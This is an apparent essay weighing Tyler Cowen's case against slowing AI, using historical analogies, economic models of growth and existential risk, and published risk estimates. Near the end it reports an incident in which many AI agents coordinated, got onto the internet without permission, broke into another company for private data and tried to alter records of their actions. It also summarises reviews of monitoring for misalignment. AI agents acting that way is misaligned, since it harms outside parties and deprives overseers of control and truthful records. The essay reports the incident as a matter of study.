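Cowen's distrust of long arguments is well founded. If each step of a nine-step argument has an 80 percent chance of being right given the ones before, the whole argument has only a 13 percent chance. At 70 percent per step, the chance is 4 percent. People also tend to be too sure of each step and to miss some steps. Cowen adds that the more someone argues about the distant future, the more predictable it seems to them, although they have learned nothing new about it.

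This defence has limits. Anyone can make a conclusion look improbable by splitting it into more steps, and the same disaster may have several routes to it, whose probabilities add up. A 13 percent chance of extinction would still be an emergency.

Cowen's other good point is that destruction is much easier to describe than adaptation. In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers were in farming. Many people could have predicted that machines would take most of those jobs, but almost nobody could have predicted that the workers' great-grandchildren would be web designers and physiotherapists. Millions of people worked out the adjustment separately, each knowing a small part of it. This is the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea of how markets work, and Cowen appeals to it when he says that one's "inner Hayekian" should eventually take over. Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety* supports him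 by listing other things that might doom humanity by some plausible story, including video games so absorbing that people stop having children. Since such stories can be told about so many technologies, they shouldn't count for much against any one of them.

This is a strong reply to predictions of mass unemployment or social collapse. It is a weaker reply to predictions of extinction, because people can adapt only if they survive their first mistakes.

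Cowen's own record also counts somewhat against his agnosticism. According to Aschenbrenner, when Holden Karnofsky suggested in 2022 that human-level AI might arrive soon, Cowen replied that such forecasts made his head hurt and that nobody could predict this. Many of the people who had expected rapid progress were building the systems, and several of them were also worried about the danger. Aschenbrenner put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5 percent over 20 years. The accurate forecasts of how fast AI would improve suggest that some people could see further ahead than Cowen thought possible, though they don't show that the same people are right about the danger.

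### Technologies that people did slow down

History suggests that people can sometimes hold back a powerful technology, so arguing about whether to do so isn't necessarily a waste of time. After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies. Human cloning probably isn't far out of reach, since Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys by 2018, but nearly 30 years after Dolly there is no confirmed case of a cloned human.

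Nuclear power is a closer comparison because it was already valuable when countries turned against it. Its share of the world's electricity fell from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s to about 9 percent in the early 2020s. Public fear, stricter safety rules and rising construction costs all contributed to the decline, which happened without a treaty. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, a few weeks after Cowen's post, but France kept most of its reactors and China built many new ones. Turning away from nuclear power was probably a mistake in many places, because air pollution from the coal that countries burned instead killed far more people than nuclear accidents have.

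Mowshowitz accepts that most of the technologies people have suppressed were good. He agrees with Cowen that Americans designed their society to create new things, but thinks they have got out of the habit. Alexander calls Cowen's claim nonsense. He jokes that American society is superbly designed to strangle innovation and finally has a problem that calls for doing so.

AI would be harder to hold back than cloning or nuclear power. A country that allowed human cloning would gain almost nothing over its rivals, while one that pulled ahead in AI might gain a great deal. Aschenbrenner argues that arms control is stable only when a cheat can't get far ahead. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s met this condition because they left each side with thousands of weapons, so hiding a few more would have made little difference. In AI, chips and algorithms improve every year, and if the leaders stopped,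 someone else could soon overtake them. However, training a leading model currently takes an enormous data centre full of specialised chips, which is much harder to hide than a cloning laboratory.

Ferguson (2026) reviewed the competition between the United States and China in June, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, and found little sign of an AI arms control agreement. But governments can do a lot short of a treaty that stops AI. An article in Lawfare argues that talk of a race makes every policy look like a choice between winning and losing. It argues that an American lead is worth having but should be weighed against other things. A test that delays a new model by a month might reduce that lead very little.

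Cowen doesn't regard even Chinese progress as certain. In The Long Game's February 2026 podcast interview, *AI With a Western Soul*, he gave a 10 percent chance that China's leaders will turn away from AI because they find it too threatening to their authority.

### Stagnation as a danger

The danger of stagnation is a better argument for continued technological progress than inevitability. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that during a long stagnation, humanity might get stuck at a stage where people can make terrible weapons, such as engineered diseases, but have not yet invented good defences against them. He compares this to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will eventually tire and fall unless they keep going to the top.

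The danger of stagnating at that stage accumulates over time. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 percent a year, the chance of extinction would be about 1 percent over a decade, 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. Even a stagnation that people survived could count as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent, because humanity would never achieve most of what it could have.

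Because MacAskill's argument is about centuries, it counts heavily against giving up advanced AI permanently but hardly at all against delaying it by ten years. With other dangers posing a risk of 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by more than about one percentage point. That could change if the other dangers were much larger, or if a delay were likely to become permanent, as happened with nuclear power in some countries.

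### Different views of technological history

Cowen says his conclusion becomes more obvious the longer one's historical perspective. Aschenbrenner replies that Cowen's perspective is too short, because history also includes *Homo sapiens* wiping out the Neanderthals. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the main disputes about AI's future, like this one, come less from technical disagreements than from different beliefs about how technology has changed in the past. They focus on whether AI will transform society and leave aside whether that would be good.

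They divide participants in the debate into "transformationalists", who expect human-level AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. The two groups disagree about whether a machine can really be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether progress will accelerate, stay steady or fade.

Fisher and Severini give examples of how badly simple curves can mislead both groups. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams, who had noticed that coal output kept doubling, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a leading sceptic, thinks growth usually follows an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected use to level off at around 72 percent of the population. Use in the United States has since passed 90 percent.

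Like the transformationalists, Cowen calls AI a major transformational advance, but he is as doubtful about long-range prediction as the strongest sceptics. That combination makes his argument unusual but also unstable, because his belief that the period of slow change is about to end is itself a prediction about history.

Fisher and Severini also warn that a belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling. If enough powerful companies and governments think that human-level AI is coming whatever they do, each will hurry to get there first. The claim that "there is no stasis option" is one such belief, and an influential economist who spreads it makes it slightly more likely to come true.

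Their argument that technical facts can't settle the debate looks weaker than it did in January 2025. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so it matters less in practice whether a machine can be intelligent in some deeper sense. But Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes technologists and economists as still far apart, even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that their starting beliefs may be the cause.

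### What Cowen has said since

By September 2026 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that the Singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, had already started but was very unevenly distributed. He still unloaded his own dishwasher but didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Tabarrok (2026) quoted the passage in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, a post on the blog he shares with Cowen.

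Cowen's own timetable is slower. In February he told The Long Game that AI would not make the world very different within five years, but would within 10 to 15. He estimated that governments, universities, non-profits and other slow-changing institutions make up almost half of the American economy. He expects start-ups to use AI much better, but most of the economy isn't start-ups.

Cowen's fullest case for a slow take-off, from 2025, relies on the weak links that also appear in the growth models. He notes that electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread, and he doubts any growth forecast far from 2 percent because American growth has been steady for so long. He also argues that when people and AI work together, the people will soon be the worst performers, so much of a better model's extra intelligence will be wasted.

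He has also become more specific about danger. Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026) quotes the end of a column in which he says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself", and he has the United States in mind. This is a reasonable forecast about the long-run effects of AI, but it is hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism.

Since 2023 he has also looked to financial markets for evidence. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he challenges people who fear AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out if share prices fall sharply. He takes their failure to do so as a sign that deep down they don't expect things to be so bad. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that betting against the market makes no sense given what he expects, which is that AI will boost the economy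 enormously, with a small chance that it kills everyone. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety mostly gave him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it paid off.

Cowen answers that most disasters would have frightening early stages, when people could cash in the options. The real disagreement is about whether disasters would have such stages. Suppose a $5,000 option pays $100,000 if the market crashes. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of extinction without warning, and a 2 percent chance of a crash that people survive, should expect to lose $3,000 by buying it. Refusing to buy the option is therefore evidence of what kind of disaster a person expects, but only weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

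The slow take-off is more directly relevant to his 2023 argument. If radical change is 10 to 15 years away, there is time for alignment research and sensible rules, and less reason to treat the choice as one made all at once. However, most of his bottlenecks slow down the use of AI more than its improvement. In one of his examples, AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, but patients don't benefit until the FDA approves drugs faster. The need for FDA approval wouldn't slow down someone who used the same AI to design a dangerous virus.

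## How the speed of change affects existential risk

Slower change gives people more time to prepare for a dangerous technology, but it also prolongs their exposure to other dangers. Separating risk per year from risk per discovery helps show whether a fast transition raises or lowers the total risk of extinction.

Nuclear war is a risk per year, because each year that countries keep weapons ready to launch carries some chance of disaster, and two years carry about twice the chance. The first use of an AI system far more capable than people would be a risk per discovery, because it happens only once. The danger is much the same in 2030 as in 2130 unless people use the time to make it safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called the second kind "step risk". His colleague Toby Ord later called it "transition risk".

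An invented example shows how background risk and transition risk combine. Suppose that background dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and that humanity needs another 100 years of progress to reach safety. Along the way it must develop advanced AI, which carries a 10 percent transition risk. The chance of surviving is 0.999^100 × 0.9, so the total risk is 18.6 percent. Now suppose that AI compresses the 100 years of progress into 10, and the faster pace doubles the transition risk to 20 percent. The chance of surviving is then 0.999^10 × 0.8, so the total risk is 20.8 percent.

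Haste does slightly more harm than good here, but it would be slightly beneficial on net if it raised the transition risk only to 17 percent. The break-even point depends heavily on the background risk.

| Background risk per year | Total risk over 100 years | Total risk over 10 years | Transition risk at which haste breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10.9% | 20.1% | 10.8% |
| 0.1% | 18.6% | 20.8% | 17.7% |
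| 0.3% | 33.4% | 22.4% | 31.3% |

The example also assumes that the background danger ends once the century of progress is complete. If nuclear weapons and the other background threats stayed just as dangerous afterwards, faster progress would not avoid any dangerous years. The risk over the full century would then be 27.6 percent on the fast path and 18.6 percent on the slow one.

### Why faster growth could be safer

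The fullest argument for speed comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*. (Leopold Aschenbrenner is also the critic who wanted Cowen to do more about alignment before taking the plunge.) In their simplest model, the risk in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. People pass through each level of technology once, and

risk at a level = risk per year at that level × years spent there

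Moving through each level of technology twice as fast halves the risk incurred there. Stopping is eventually fatal, as in MacAskill's argument about stagnation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. Each year might be safer than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such setbacks happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in nuclear war.

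Speed helps in this model only if the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise humanity dies out however fast it moves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the risk could fall because richer societies will pay more for safety. In their second model,

risk per year = constant × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology and x is the share of potential consumption that people keep. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for a system to detect new diseases. In the paper's illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the danger if people change nothing. If they keep their old standard of living and give up the extra half of their potential consumption, the danger falls to half its original level.

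A poor society has good reason to accept some danger in return for more goods. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have found one for pollution. In one illustration, the risk is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity then has a 65 percent chance of avoiding a self-made catastrophe forever.

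A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. A transition risk of just over 1 percent would cancel the gain, so the argument gives little support to rushing AI if doing so makes it even slightly more dangerous.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model risk per discovery. Suppose that doubling the pace of discovery multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ (zeta). The same discoveries then take half as long, so their total risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, ten experiments carry the same total risk whether they are done in one year or ten. If ζ is above 1, doing them faster increases the total risk. In the invented example, where a tenfold speed-up doubles the transition risk, ζ is about 1.3.

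Good policy makes haste less harmful. If society is already making sacrifices for safety, and chooses them well, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

where γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With the paper's illustrative figures, the limit is 5, which is very generous. But in the same illustration society makes no such sacrifices for another 25 years, and until then the limit is 1. The higher limit also depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments for the price of one. Testing wastewater for new diseases works like that, but protective equipment doesn't, because every laboratory has to buy its own.

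### What the growth argument assumes

The hopeful result holds only if everything that affects safety speeds up together, or if policy makes up the difference. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which dangerous technology advances with research, but safety measures improve only with the passage of time. In that case, a large enough acceleration can reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero. People fear something similar from AI, which might speed up research tenfold without making parliaments or treaty negotiations any faster.

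Who makes the decisions also matters. In the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an early reader of Aschenbrenner's first draft objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. The newer model doesn't resolve this objection, because it assumes a single planner who weighs consumption against safety for everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently bad policy could overturn their result. They cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that present policy on existential risk is far from optimal, even by the standards of people who care little about the distant future.

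The paper responds better to a different objection. According to a summary of *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the 2020 version linked danger to consumption, when the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version links danger to technology, and the yearly risk can still rise and then fall.

The latest version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, adds that faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. The paper is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that growth of 30 percent a year would be safer than 2 percent, because the safest rate could be above zero and still well below the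 rate AI might bring. 2PM therefore goes too far in taking the paper as a reason not to slow down.

### How much risk the benefits are worth

Even if haste makes extinction more likely, the benefits might be large enough to justify it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much risk would be worth taking. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. (Jones says he made up the 1 percent.) Another year is worth it as long as

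yearly extinction risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six years of an average person's consumption. The loss from using AI for a year is therefore 0.01 × 6, or 6 percent, which is less than the 10 percent gain. As people get richer, they value life more highly relative to goods, and they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

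How soon that happens depends on γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

The yearly risk is a made-up number. If it is 2 percent instead of 1, the cost is 12 percent and people should never start, whichever value of γ is right. In the first row, this changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none.

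Jones's second model assumes that adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and compares the result with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. The model also allows AI to make consumption infinite immediately. With γ at 2, infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better than it is today, and ordinary growth would eventually provide most of that improvement. The largest extinction risk worth taking for infinite consumption is therefore about 7 percent.

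Longer lives change the answer far more. In the columns marked "longer lives", AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
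| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a γ of 1.5, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner use as a central estimate, Jones's formula gives about 10 percent for fast growth alone and 34 percent for fast growth with longer lives.

Jones explains that death rates and extinction risk are "in the same units". A tenth house is worth much less than the first, but extra years of life don't lose value this way. In the model, people give each future year 1 percent less weight than the one before and have a 1 percent chance of dying each year, so the value of a future year falls by about 2 percent for each year it is further away. Halving the death rate reduces this decline to 1.5 percent, which makes the whole future worth a third more. For that gain alone, people should accept up to a 25 percent risk of losing everything.

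Cowen's passing remark about biomedicine matters more than it first appears, because the 29 percent figure assumes that people can get longer lives only from AI. If biomedicine halved the death rate without advanced AI, the acceptable risk from AI would fall back to about 4 percent under the same equations. If trials and manufacturing instead delayed AI's reduction in death rates by 20 years, the acceptable risk would fall only to about 23 percent.

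Caring more about the distant future doesn't necessarily make people more cautious in this model. If they hardly discount the future and AI brings only infinite wealth, the acceptable risk at a γ of 2 falls from 7 percent to 3 percent. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. But Jones's planner has to adopt AI now or never, and someone who hardly discounts the future would lose little by waiting 50 years for a safer version.

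Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out spending on safety and the option of delay. Tom Houlden extended *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses, and in a corrected version of his code, some pauses were worthwhile. Jones's model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would regard extinction as much worse, because it also prevents everything later generations could have done.

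### When to launch

Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made many people worry about AI, has since argued that waiting is dangerous too. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die fairly soon unless medicine improves enormously.

He considers only the interests of people who already exist. On average they have about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would lengthen the average life if

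(1 − risk of death) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. The enormous figure therefore depends mostly on an end to ageing, which no treatment has yet been shown even to slow in people.

The choice is rarely between launching AI now and never launching it, so most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait. Suppose that 2.5 percent of people die each year and that safety research cuts the remaining risk from AI by a tenth each year. When the risk is 50 percent, a year's delay raises the chance of a safe launch from 50 to 55 percent. This is a relative gain of 10 percent, which easily outweighs the 2.5 percent of people who die in the meantime. When the risk has fallen to 20 percent, another year raises the chance from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of only 2.5 percent, so there is no longer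 a reason to wait. The risk takes about nine years to fall that far. Bostrom's own calculations similarly favour delays of less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

The answer is very different if the aim is to avoid extinction, because a year's delay then adds only the background risk, perhaps 0.1 percent. With the same safety progress, people should wait until the risk from AI falls to about 1 percent, which takes roughly 37 years. Bostrom leaves this perspective for future work, so his paper is about lengthening the lives of people alive today and doesn't show that haste makes humanity more likely to survive.

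Bostrom's advice is more cautious than one would expect from the 97 percent figure. In many of his scenarios, it is best to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers will probably learn fastest at that point because they can test the real system. If they keep finding problems, they should wait longer. The plan works only if someone can enforce the pause, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

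A medical breakthrough could justify a much longer wait for superintelligence, which would leave more time for work on AI safety. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence if people knew that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years without it. Most people alive now could still expect to see the launch, and the wait would lead to fewer extra deaths than a ten-year wait at current death rates.

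In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly favouring a rush and finds that position abhorrent. The simplest version of the argument considers only average years of life. By that measure, a plan certain to kill almost 97 percent of people would be acceptable as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years. The average also hides a conflict of interest, which Bostrom discusses. An early launch suits people who are old, ill or poor, while people who are young and comfortable gain more from waiting.

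### Why threats may outrun defences

All these models reduce the harm of haste to one or two numbers. To better show where that harm could come from, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* to imagine all the discoveries and upheavals of the century after 1925 happening in ten years. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

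If everything sped up tenfold, including human thought, the same events would just happen in a tenth of the time. But people can't think ten times as fast, so the speedup would be more like a normal century in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020, American regulators held their public meeting on the first Covid vaccine almost a month after its trial results came out, partly because they had to give at least 15 days' notice.

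MacAskill and Moorhouse's example gives a reason to expect ζ to be above 1. Ten dangerous decisions in one year are probably more dangerous than one a year for ten years, because the same leaders have to make all of them and have no time to learn from the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they aren't arguing that faster progress would be worse overall. It could also bring better medicine and wiser advice.

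Chan and colleagues add that AI may speed up some threats more than the defences against them. It could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. An outbreak that begins with 100 cases and doubles every week will reach about 100 million cases after 20 weeks if nothing slows it. The first Covid vaccines took days to design and months to test, so faster design would have saved very little time.

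The gap could be smaller in computer security, where attackers and defenders both work at the speed of software. But someone still has to install the fixes, and a hospital may be unable to shut down its systems every time a fix is ready.

Existential risk also depends on the order of discoveries. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is more dangerous if it arrives before reliable safeguards against misuse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce risk more than changing the speed of all research. This also supports the case for medical progress without advanced AI, if that progress strengthens defences first.

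Jones argues that weak links in the economy slow AI's benefits but may speed up its dangers, because an attacker has to break only one link. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, unlimited software would make the economy only about 2 percent richer, while cutting software's output to a tenth would make it 15 percent poorer. Modest growth therefore does not guarantee that AI is harmless.

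AI systems could cause a disaster without rebelling. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage. He thinks that people will probably discover some eventually if institutions stay as they are, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. An AI that always obeyed its user could still help a doomsday cult. Once such a recipe became known, that single discovery would add to the risk in every later year.

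Faster change could also make AI harder to control. Chan and colleagues point out that as people do less of the research, they lose chances to notice mistakes, and eventually the expertise to correct them. They describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal AI agents separate tests of hacking skill. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to alter the records of what they had done. The incident shows that many agents can evade their intended limits together, though not that such systems could threaten humanity.

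A sudden lead in AI might also let one country or company overpower the institutions that normally restrain it. Rivals that feared this could attack first. But Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up safety research too. They add that systems might surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before they do in everything else, which would leave more time to respond.

### Estimates for AI and engineered pandemics

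Published estimates of these risks are judgements, because there are no past cases to count. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century. In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of answering short-term forecasting questions) estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The table gives the median estimate for each group.

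| Estimate | AI | Engineered pandemics | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | 3% | 17% |
| Specialists | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.01% | 1% |

All three sets of estimates put the risk from AI well above the risk from engineered pandemics. Ord's figures should be somewhat higher than the others because they include existential catastrophes that people survive, but that can't explain most of the gap, which is about 25-fold for AI and 300-fold for pandemics. The two risks also overlap, since AI could help someone engineer a pathogen, so faster AI progress might raise both.

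Decisions about speed depend more on how the risks compare with one another than on how large each one is. The background risk without AI is about 0.08 percent a year on Ord's figures, 0.04 percent on the specialists' and 0.008 percent on the superforecasters'. If advanced AI would end those other dangers, a ten-year delay makes extinction less likely only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 8, 13 or 21 percent respectively. On Ord's figures, the risk from AI would have to fall from 10 percent to about 9.2 percent.

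By these rough calculations, people who disagree enormously about the danger could still agree that a delay is worthwhile if they believed ten more years of safety work could remove about a fifth of the risk. Natural dangers hardly affect the result. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, so nearly all of the background risk comes from human activity.

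### Why the risk from present systems seems low

None of those estimates describes the AI systems in use today. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe from misalignment. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training.

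The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

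METR had much more access to Anthropic's data for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger from automated AI research. METR agrees that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but also considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

AI models' limited capabilities provide protection against existential risk, but that protection disappears as the models improve. If the improvement takes ten years, developers have ten years to replace the lost protection with monitoring and alignment methods that work on stronger systems. An intelligence explosion could leave them only a few months.
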